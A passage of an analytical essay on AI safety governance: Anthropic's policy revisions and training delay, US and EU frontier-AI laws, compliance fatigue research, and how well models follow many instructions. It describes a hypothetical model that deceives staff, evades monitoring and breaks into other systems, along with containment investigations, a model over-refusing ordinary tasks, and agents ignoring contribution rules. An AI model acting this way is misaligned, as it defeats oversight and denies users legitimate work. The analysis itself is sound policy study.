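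Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to use the escape clause, and granted that this would not obviously have been wrong. He decided against it partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans to follow. He also thought that changing the policy at the last moment would look much worse, and that this moment might come fairly soon.

### Meeting the threshold in November 2026

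*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus Anthropic wrote as it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration of its research until after the fact. On 2 November, it admitted that this had happened before, and said it might "imminently" meet the threshold for automated research in its Responsible Scaling Policy. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In a system card dated the day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

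The decision had been close for months. In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up progress by less than the required factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of the report that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

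These events offer some support for Karnofsky's argument about pressure. The new threshold is adapted from one that would have required security against governments under the old policy. Once that requirement was gone, Anthropic declared the new threshold met based on a forecast, before any single model had clearly crossed it. A company determined to deny the danger would have waited. A critic can reply that the declaration was easy to make because it had so few consequences.

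Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the policy then in force, requires the company to delay development or deployment in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then wait until it can strongly argue that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make the same kind of argument. Anthropic must then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

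Neither situation fits late 2026 well. In the first, Anthropic would have to show that nobody else was close, which would be hard because Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second requires strong evidence about safeguards that competitors mostly keep private.

Yet Anthropic did slow down. On 30 November, Amodei announced steps that he called voluntary and unilateral. The company had postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

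| Step | Did the RSP require it? |
|---|---|
| Discuss in risk reports whether models have crossed a threshold | Yes |
| Obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report | Only if the report covers a model that has itself crossed the threshold |
| Pursue the Roadmap's goals on security, monitoring and alignment | Yes, but Anthropic can change the goals and does not treat them as hard commitments |
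| Delay pretraining by at least six weeks | No |
| Pause general release of new frontier models | No |
| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, as an experiment | No |

Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a particular model has crossed the threshold, but it based its decision on future models and the overall pace of progress. The company could therefore meet the threshold without having to obtain a review. This has not mattered much so far, because Anthropic had already shared its August report with METR.

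### What the delay shows

The forecasts behind the threshold decision may have influenced the delay, but no rule connected them. Amodei explained that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security before it trained the next generation of models. The company made that decision proactively and not because of an incident, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

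Amodei called a six-week delay to the training run "very substantial" in such a close race, but Lifland disagreed. The AI Futures Project's model suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although the forecasters think this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because other research continues while the run is delayed.

The 14-day wait could matter more, though it attracted less attention. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept the wait in place throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later.

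These figures measure only how long dangerous capabilities take to arrive. Anthropic said the delay was meant to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its next model, so it could be worthwhile even if it didn't postpone those capabilities. That depends on what the company achieves in those six weeks.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work, which would be a lot of effort to keep up a pretence.

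The delay is also an imperfect test of Karnofsky's fear that a company would hurt itself by slowing down alone. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. But six weeks is far shorter than the years Karnofsky thought the old promise might require, and public concern about AI had grown since February. Investors might react differently to an open-ended halt.

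For outsiders, the main drawback of a voluntary delay is that they can't easily tell when it should end. Amodei may extend this one if he is not satisfied with progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). So Anthropic judges whether it has reached its own higher standard. Under the old policy, the test would have been whether the company could protect its models from governments. That is also hard to judge, but an outsider could at least have argued that the company had failed it.

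## Rules that laws and outside bodies add

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because the promise was its own. But American states and the European Union now also impose rules that developers can't rewrite. Most are short and leave the details to developers. A developer's own rulebook still grows, because staff usually need several internal rules to comply with one outside rule.

### From one legal sentence to five internal rules

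California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) points out. A cautious company might respond in five steps:

- *Interpretation:* lawyers write a test for which changes are material.
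- *Safety margin:* in case a regulator disagrees, they tell staff to treat everything except typing errors as material, and set an internal deadline of 20 days.
- *Documentation:* for every change, someone records why it was or wasn't material.
- *Audit evidence:* a manager signs and dates each record and files it where an auditor can find it.
- *Training:* everyone who edits the framework takes a yearly course on the procedure.

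The company is invented, but each step is reasonable on its own. If California later defined the term, the company could drop its own test and probably the margin too, but somebody would have to notice that and delete them.

Gasunie's staff described a similar cascade from European rules down to company procedures. But *Selvpåført bureaukrati i kommunerne* (Ejersbo, Houlberg and Pedersen, 2019) found that internal rules in two Danish municipalities also grew for local reasons, such as political attention and the wish to treat people equally, though national regulation seemed to matter too.

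### Fish farms and cargo ships

The most detailed account of this process is *How deregulation can become overregulation* (Størkersen, Thorvaldsen and colleagues, 2020), a study of why Norwegian companies had so many safety rules when the government had written so few. Norway requires fish farms and coastal ships to set up a safety management system that suits their work, and largely lets them decide what goes in it. In 2017 the researchers interviewed 35 people at seven salmon-farming companies and ten navigators from six shipping companies.

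Practical work is hard to inspect, so companies turned it into paperwork that auditors could read. Managers also feared blame. One of them said that "one gets hung" if something goes wrong in a task without a written procedure.

Audits then produced more rules. An auditor faulted one ship for not planning each voyage, although its chief officer said the crew did plan them and they were all the same. A company has to resolve every finding, and adding a procedure is an easy way to satisfy the auditor. Shipping companies often bought ready-made systems, some written for large offshore vessels. One crew had to replace its simple sheets with 23 binders, though it later cut them down.

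The interviews show how people explain the growth, but not how large it was. Størkersen and colleagues did not count rules or compare these companies with others under detailed government regulation, so the study can't establish that stepping back produces more bureaucracy than regulating in detail. They also left out positive comments about safety management and acknowledge that their material is "negatively skewed". Even so, some interviewees valued the checks. One fish farm manager said frequent private audits made staff practise small things they would otherwise not think about.

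The new AI laws resemble Norway's approach, since they mostly specify what developers must address and let them decide how. The largest developers had written their own frameworks before the laws arrived, so they had less need of a ready-made system than newcomers, who may be more tempted to adopt one. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), based mainly on the EU's code of practice, provides sample text and blank sections for a hypothetical developer. METR warns that the framework is not necessarily ideal, but a company in a hurry could still fill in the blanks and end up like the cargo ships with offshore manuals.

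### What large developers now have to do

The main requirements and commitments, as of 5 December 2026, are:

| Source | Status | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A public framework on ten topics; a report with each new model; regular summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same, plus registration and faster incident reports | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
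| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | Signed in July 2026 | Risk frameworks and yearly independent audits | Law |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Powers to fine since August 2026 | A safety framework; a report on each model; incident reports | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; signing the code is voluntary |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed on 29 September 2026 | A safety team and an outside auditor by 31 December; standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | Voluntary |

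The figures for fines in the two older state laws come from Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* and Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) describes the duties in Illinois. Illinois modelled its law on the other two, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to the Accord's deadlines. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.

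New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026, before anyone had to comply with it. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought it close to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. As a result, developers don't have to write two completely different frameworks.

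Some differences remain. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten topics, while the bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) requires a description "in detail" of how it "handles" them. A careful lawyer would write to satisfy the stricter wording.

New York may add more requirements. Its financial regulator has broad power to write rules, and Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire*, reported that Hochul had raised the possibility of a compulsory "kill switch". The state's duties apply in addition to those under other laws, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026).

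Audits could easily be duplicated. Under its RSP, Anthropic already commissions a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Illinois requires yearly audits, and the Accord calls for an outside auditor. One auditor might do all three jobs, but only if the standards are compatible. Anthropic's review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", which is close to what the Norwegian navigators complained about.

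### The paperwork for one model

Suppose a large developer starts using a new model internally on 1 January 2027 and releases it in America and Europe on 1 March. The model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, which makes it a "frontier model" in California and New York. The developer has signed the EU code and, like Anthropic, publishes a risk report every three to six months. By the end of June it would have produced roughly the following:

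| Document | Recipient | Deadline | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the model meets the EU's computing threshold | European Commission | Two weeks after the company knows | 1 |
| Safety and security report on the model | European Commission | By release | 1 |
| Technical documentation | Regulators on request; part of it to firms building on the model | By release | 1 |
| Summary of training data | Public | By release | 1 |
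| Transparency report | Public | By release | 1 |
| Summary of risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months | 2 |
| The same summary | New York's financial regulator | Every three months, unless agreed otherwise | 2 |
| Risk report | Public | Every three to six months | 1 |

That makes ten documents, not counting changes to the frameworks themselves. But one system card can serve as the transparency report in both states, and GovAI notes that Anthropic's risk reports contain broadly the information that California and the EU expect in their own reports. The ten documents might therefore require only about five substantial pieces of work.

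However, developers can't always give regulators and the public the same document. California requires public disclosure, while the EU requires disclosure to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A developer may therefore need one version with trade secrets for regulators and one without them for the public. The California law also requires the developer to describe and justify each redaction and to keep the redacted information for five years.

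An incident would add more deadlines. Suppose that on 10 April staff discover that the model deceived them during ordinary work, got round their monitoring, and broke into another company's systems. If they think the model has seriously raised the risk of a catastrophe, the developer must tell New York within 72 hours, by 13 April. The EU code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, until 15 April, and California allows fifteen, until 25 April. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The developer will probably write one procedure around the shortest deadlines, so in practice it would report to California by New York's deadline too.

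Yet the state laws might not cover a very similar incident. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), limits "critical safety incidents" to those involving death, injury or catastrophic harm. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade control, outside a test designed to provoke this, and thereby materially increases catastrophic risk. If an agent escaped a test and hacked a stranger's computer without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone, the incident would probably not qualify.

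European officials are looking into incidents of roughly this kind at Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers such testing. Even if they are right, both companies now have a reason to write more rules about containment and keep proof that staff follow them.

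### Anthropic's second framework

Anthropic has tried to keep legal requirements from making its main policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), longer. In December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to cover SB 53 and other laws. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the RSP will remain a voluntary statement of what the company considers best practice. In the RSP, Anthropic says it doesn't want to "expand it to address every obligation we face".

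California's SB 53 and Anthropic's RSP define catastrophe differently. SB 53's definition covers a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The RSP's covers existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. A cyberattack that caused two billion dollars in damage would clearly meet SB 53's definition but probably not the RSP's.

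Some risks now appear only in the compliance framework. When Anthropic introduced that framework, it covered cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons. Two months later, version 3.0 of the RSP no longer covered any of these. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may have come to think them unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale the RSP addresses. California's law still requires Anthropic to deal with these risks, so the RSP's shorter list makes the reduction in what the company governs look larger than it was.

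So the second framework mostly moves rules instead of limiting them, which is still useful. When a law changes, Anthropic can rewrite the legal document without reopening an argument about the RSP's thresholds, and if a law disappears, it knows where to look for rules to delete. But staff have to know which framework applies to a decision, or follow both.

The split may also affect what the company is willing to promise. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so breaking an ambitious promise in that document could lead to a fine. Because the same promise carries less legal risk in a voluntary policy, companies have a reason to keep the legal document modest and put more ambitious promises in the voluntary one. Anthropic has divided its promises this way. However, SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk,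 and that ban seems broad enough to cover claims about the RSP.

Federal law might reduce the duplication. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it said it would prefer federal rules to a "patchwork" of state ones. But in a policy proposal, Anthropic argues that Congress should override state laws only for the specific functions that the federal rules cover, and only if those rules are at least as strong as the strongest measures in the proposal. If Congress took this advice, some state duties would continue alongside the federal ones.

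A developer could prepare for this by keeping a list that matches each internal rule to the legal duty it meets. Without one, staff who want to delete a rule after a law changes will struggle to prove that nothing else depends on that rule.

### Meta's product reviews

Meta has been under an outside requirement of this kind for longer than SB 53 has been in force. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined the company, then called Facebook, five billion dollars for privacy violations and imposed a twenty-year order. The order requires Meta to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product, service or practice before launch, and to document its decisions. Meta also has to produce quarterly reports and submit to an outside assessor. Requiring a review every time makes the duty hard to evade, but it also means staff must review many harmless changes.

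In May 2025, NPR reported on internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of Meta's risk assessments, which by then covered more than privacy. Previously, human reviewers normally had to approve a change. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch.

Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing those decisions, and that human experts would still assess new and complicated issues. Critics doubted that automation would stay limited to low-risk decisions. NPR reported that the documents showed Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at the company, warned that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts. Krieger also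 said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

Both accounts could be right, depending on how well Meta sorts its cases. Suppose reviewers spend an hour on each of 1,000 changes a month. If software handles 900 of them, the reviewers have ten hours for each of the remaining 100, which could make the process much safer. But if 2% of the 900 are dangerous, 18 dangerous changes a month will reach users without human review. The product teams who answer the questionnaire want to launch, so they have a reason to describe their changes as harmless.

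The old process didn't guarantee safety either. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply fully with the order, and said that the outside assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in its privacy programme. Meta called the accusation a political stunt. The order has kept Meta from abolishing the reviews, but it hasn't determined how carefully Meta conducts them.

European rules may have done more to preserve human judgement. NPR reported that Meta's headquarters in Ireland would keep making decisions about products and data in the EU. That would count in favour of outside rules, though it doesn't show that the European reviews were better.

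### Can a law prevent quiet weakening?

The best argument for outside rules is that a company can't revise a statute. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends transparency laws, arguing that they hold developers to their safety commitments without prescribing methods that soon go out of date. Anthropic similarly wrote in its December 2025 announcement that SB 53 ensures developers can't abandon these practices "quietly later".

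SB 53 fixes the topics that a framework must cover, but the developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards. It can weaken them, but must then publish the new text and a justification. If the law had been in force in April 2025, OpenAI would have had to justify its revised Preparedness Framework, but not necessarily list the six weakened duties missing from its log.

Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is a clearer test, because it came less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The law didn't prevent the change. The promise was in the voluntary RSP, and even if it had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have met the law's requirement by explaining the change, which it did the same day anyway.

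The state fines are also small for companies of this size. SB 53's duties for large developers apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a million-dollar fine is less than 0.2% of revenue for any of them. By contrast, the EU's Act allows a fine of up to $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover. For the state laws, embarrassment is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine, but it only works if someone notices the breach. New York is hiring people to look for breaches. In November 2026, its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

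Laws can also become rigid, and a developer can't fix a bad one. California and New York both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Better methods keep letting developers get the same abilities from less computing power, so a dangerous model could fall below that threshold. California's law, SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but legislators must vote to change them. Anthropic, by contrast, revised its own threshold for automated research twice in four months.

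## What a heavy rule load does to compliance

As rules, checks and warnings pile up, whether from laws or from a developer's own framework, the people who must follow them may take less care over each one. This decline is known as *compliance fatigue*. People may also slip into *surface compliance*, meeting the letter of a rule without doing what it was written to achieve.

People tend to blame both on having too many rules, but there are at least three possible causes. Suppose a safety engineer at an invented developer has to complete 40 checks before a launch:

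- *Limited attention:* the engineer has two working days, so each check gets about 24 minutes.
- *Conflict between linked rules:* one rule says to test the final version of the model, and another says to deliver the results a week before release, but colleagues keep changing the model until the last day.
- *Loss of belief:* one check has never found anything, so the engineer ticks the box without looking.

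More time would help with the first problem but wouldn't resolve the conflict. It would also do little for the useless check, because the engineer still wouldn't look.

### Complicated rules in restaurants

In *The Effects of Rule Complexity on Organizational Noncompliance and Remediation*, David Lehman, Bruce Cooil and Rangaraj Ramanujam tested whether some rules are harder to follow than others. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for faults in the organisations that broke rules. Their study was one of the first to examine the rules themselves, according to Vanderbilt University's *why some rules are meant to be broken* (2019).

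Health inspectors in Santa Monica, California, checked 289 restaurants against 86 food safety rules. Researchers analysed 1,011 inspections from 2007 to 2010, which contained 81,266 judgements about whether a restaurant had met a rule. Restaurants had good reason to comply, since they had to post their grade near the front door, but the average inspection still found nearly five violations.

The study measured a rule's complexity in two ways. A rule's *components* are the sections of the state food code that it covers. Its *connections* are the other rules that, if broken, could cause this one to be broken too. Restaurants broke the rule about clean food-contact surfaces, which has four components and five connections, in about 13% of inspections, compared with 6% for the average rule.

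| Change in the rule | Chance of violation, if the restaurant met the rule last time | Chance of violation, if it broke the rule last time |
|---|---|---|
| From one component to three | Up 1.2 percentage points | Down 0.6 points (may be chance) |
| From no connections to one | Up 2.2 points | Up 1.5 points |
| Both | Up 3.4 points | Up 0.9 points (may be chance) |

Together, the two changes raised a restaurant's chance of violating a rule it had followed last time from about 4.3% to 7.7%, a 78% increase.

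The study found that violations rose by only about one percentage point when a rule had extra sections. If a restaurant had an independent 4% chance of breaking each section, the violation rate would rise from 4% for a one-section rule to about 11.5% for a three-section rule. Restaurants also fixed violations of these longer rules at least as well as violations of simpler ones.

Connections between rules made them harder to follow and made violations harder to fix. The researchers suggest that managers may miss the real cause of a violation because they look for it close to the rule the inspector marked. A restaurant marked down for dirty surfaces might buy a stronger cleaner when the real problem is a lack of hot water.

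All the restaurants faced the same 86 rules, so the study is evidence about the effect of complicated rules but not about the effect of having more or fewer of them. The result for connections is also partly true by definition, because the inspectors' guide lists two rules as connected only if breaking one could break the other.

At AI developers, the closest equivalent is a threshold that several other requirements depend on, such as Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Linked rules may be easier to break, but they may also get more attention, since the Canadian health organisation described earlier revised its guidelines more often once others cited them.

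### Why clinicians ignore warnings

In *Safety climate in health care organizations*, Katz-Navon, Naveh and Stern (2005) examined four elements of a hospital's safety climate: its procedures, the flow of safety information, managers' safety practices, and the priority given to safety. Later researchers usually cite the study for a U-shaped result, in which units with moderately detailed procedures had fewer treatment errors than units with very sparse or very detailed ones. This doesn't establish that too much detail causes errors, because units with many errors may respond by writing more detailed procedures.

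Computerised warnings provide better data because the software records every response. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City over three and a half years. They received about 1.27 million reminders (for example, that a patient was due for a vaccine) and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

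For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians in the study were 30% less likely to accept any given one. If clinicians who see three reminders per visit accept 24% of them, those who see five would accept about 12% (24% × 0.7 × 0.7). The total accepted would fall from 0.72 to 0.59 per visit, despite the extra reminders. The median clinician already received 3.2 per visit.

Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. More than a quarter of all reminders were such repeats.

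Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, so a heavy workload alone doesn't seem to be the cause. Fading novelty, another popular explanation, also fits poorly, since acceptance of six new reminders didn't decline steadily over time. The effect of repeats fits loss of belief better, because a doctor who has already decided against a test learns nothing from a second reminder about it.

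Ancker and colleagues cite other studies with different results. In one, the response rate to a new alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. A review found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. Ancker and colleagues' own study compared different clinicians, so it can't show that one doctor would accept more reminders if the software displayed fewer. Clinicians can also be right to ignore a reminder.

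Research on nurses suggests that the number of alerts affects compliance. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses in British hospitals who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported a greater loss of vigilance, than those who received fewer than 10. But the study relied partly on the nurses' self-reports.

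Asking people whether they feel fatigued can also give the wrong answer. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some clinicians reported less fatigue from useless alerts. One explained that staff didn't rely on them, so "there's no fatigue involved". A staff survey at an AI developer could have the same problem, because people who ignore a rule may be the least bothered by it.

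### The compliance budget

Office workers also weigh rules against the rest of their jobs. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their decisions depended heavily on how much of a burden compliance would be to them personally and what they would gain from it. The researchers proposed that people have a limited *compliance budget*. People tolerate the burden of rules up to a point, then comply less.

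Suppose an employee will tolerate 20 minutes of security rules a day, and the existing ones take 18. A new ten-minute rule would push the total past the limit, so the employee would have to drop something, probably the most annoying rule rather than the least useful one. If so, a pointless new rule can reduce compliance with an important, unrelated old one. Beautement and colleagues conclude that organisations should use employees' limited tolerance where compliance matters most, and that organisations can influence where the limit lies.

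Seventeen interviews are enough to suggest this idea but not to show that people have such a limit. *Comply or die is dead*, a follow-up with 126 employees, identified the conflict between security and productive work as a central reason employees broke the rules. That finding fits the budget idea, but also the simpler view that people cut corners whenever they are behind. To find a limit, researchers would have to add rules one at a time and see whether compliance suddenly drops. Ancker's statistical model assumed that each extra reminder had the same proportional effect, so it couldn't have detected a sudden drop.

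The University of Arkansas's *Researchers Show How Regulatory Compliance Fluctuates* describes research on companies that switch between following regulations and returning to old habits around inspections. Their behavior depends on whether they know the inspection date. Most gradually stop switching, partly because it is inefficient and partly because new managers have no attachment to the old routines. Compliance put on for inspectors can therefore become lasting, at least where inspections continue.

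Managers also have to decide what to do when people keep breaking a rule. Geiger and Schröder (2014), in *Ever-Changing Routines?*, distinguish three responses: keeping the rule as it is, rethinking it, and letting practice drift away from it. Drift is the worst for a safety process, because the written rule no longer describes what people do.

### What AI developers have measured

Anthropic has published a measure of fatigue, but it covers users of its coding tool, not the company's safety staff. Claude Code, which uses Anthropic's Claude models to write and run software, originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and described an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default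 in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most requests are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented, so they were willing to say no to some questions. But about 62% had avoided smaller requests by turning permission checks off at some point or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

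Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers to find out whether people would notice a real danger. In each session, the firm replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline looks like fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers to begin with. They also worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic published the results to support its own product, *auto mode*, in which an AI classifier reviews the requests instead. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

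Even early in a session, before they had much time to get tired, testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands. Fatigue made them miss more, but they caught so few at the start that giving people fewer requests would probably help less than the decline over a session alone suggests.

The experiment also shows a good way to test a safety rule. Anthropic planted a danger and counted how many people caught it, so it didn't have to wait for rare accidents to learn whether the check worked. The classifier that replaced this check misses things too. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

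These figures don't cover the employees who run Anthropic's safety tests or approve its launches. A developer could measure their attention in a similar way by occasionally planting a known error in a draft safety report, recording how many reviewers noticed, and correcting the error before anyone relied on the report. This would be more informative than counting signatures, because reviewers who only skim the report also sign it.

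Press accounts of rushed testing describe a shortage of time. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into about a week. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's newer models got only days, compared with months for GPT-4. Neither account shows that the number of rules was the problem, because either cutting half the tests or delaying the launch would have relieved the pressure.

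Staff under pressure can also miss a deadline, as Anthropic's staff did in the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The delay counted as a violation, although rushed tests finished on time would have counted as compliance.

### When AI models have to follow the rules

Agents now do much of the work at AI developers, and auto mode is the default for all use of Claude Code inside Anthropic. People usually give agents rules as written instructions, so it matters how many instructions a model can follow at once.

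Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write business reports that included up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best models included 68% of them. Arize, which sells AI monitoring tools, repeated the test with newer models in 2026 and reported in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* that the limit had risen from a few hundred words to about 2,000. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words when given 5,000.

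The test is much easier than following a safety policy, because including one word rarely makes it harder to include another. Some failures also had causes other than forgetting. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes refused the task, apparently because its safety filter misclassified combinations of ordinary words as a dangerous request. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its entire output limit on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

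Models do far worse when instructions affect the same text. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to 12 requirements at a time, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or avoiding a certain letter. With eight requirements, the models met each one about 41% of the time on average but all eight only 5.7% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, fell below a 50% success rate at seven requirements, and twelve models did so at three or fewer.

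Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, so a model that follows each of 20 rules 95% of the time follows all of them only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), even if the rules never conflict. This calculation works for a single model but not for the averages above, where it would predict less than 0.1% (0.41⁸). The actual figure is higher because the averages combine strong and weak models. If one model follows each rule 90% of the time and another 10%, their average is 50%, but the stronger model still follows all eight rules about 43% of the time.

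Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, instead attribute the drop in compliance to conflicts between instructions. They gave three models between one and twenty instructions. All three followed a single instruction about 96% of the time, but when given twenty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. The worst source of conflict was an instruction to answer in JSON, a strict data format, which is incompatible with nine of the others.

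The two studies' results differ partly because the researchers chose their instructions differently. Vasileva removed combinations that no answer could satisfy. Anand and Chattaraj kept them because real prompts also contain contradictions. They drew from a pool of 22 instructions, so about nine in ten of their largest sets would contain both the JSON instruction and one incompatible with it.

The paper also estimates that about 12% of the compatible pairs interfere, but it gives a 95% interval of 4.6% to 11.6%, so this figure needs correcting. The results still show that contradictions can do a lot of damage if nobody looks for them. A developer whose teams add instructions separately should expect some contradictions.

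Reorganising the instructions helped the weaker models. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 group the instructions, merge overlapping ones and state which took priority in a conflict. Across the larger sets, the share of instructions followed then rose by 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and about 3 points for Gemini, but Sonnet itself did not improve. Vasileva found that asking models to plan first made no difference, and that letting them correct their answers or try five times helped them handle only one or two more requirements.

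An experiment with ordinary coding tasks found much less of a problem. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports on 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, mostly with Sonnet 4.6, in which the agent had to put a short comment at the start of every function it wrote. Expanding the instruction file from 25 lines to 500 made no detectable difference to how often it did so, and neither did adding a second file that told it not to write such comments.

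This is consistent with Vasileva, because McMillan measured compliance with only one very easy rule. The agent may have broken more of the other rules as the file grew. But the result suggests that a long rulebook does little to reduce compliance with a simple rule, and that the number of rules that apply to the same piece of work matters more.

Compliance did fall during a session. Each additional function reduced the odds of compliance by about 5.6%, although the decline was uneven and varied between tasks. McMillan hadn't planned to test this, so the finding needs confirmation. If it is confirmed, developers should check an agent's later work more carefully, as they should with the later decisions of a person who has already approved 50 requests.

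Sometimes an agent never reads the rule. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects that restrict AI contributions. In 347 runs, the agents opened the relevant policy only 12 times. Compliance was mixed for rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI, and no agent complied with rules that required it to refuse the work or hand it over.

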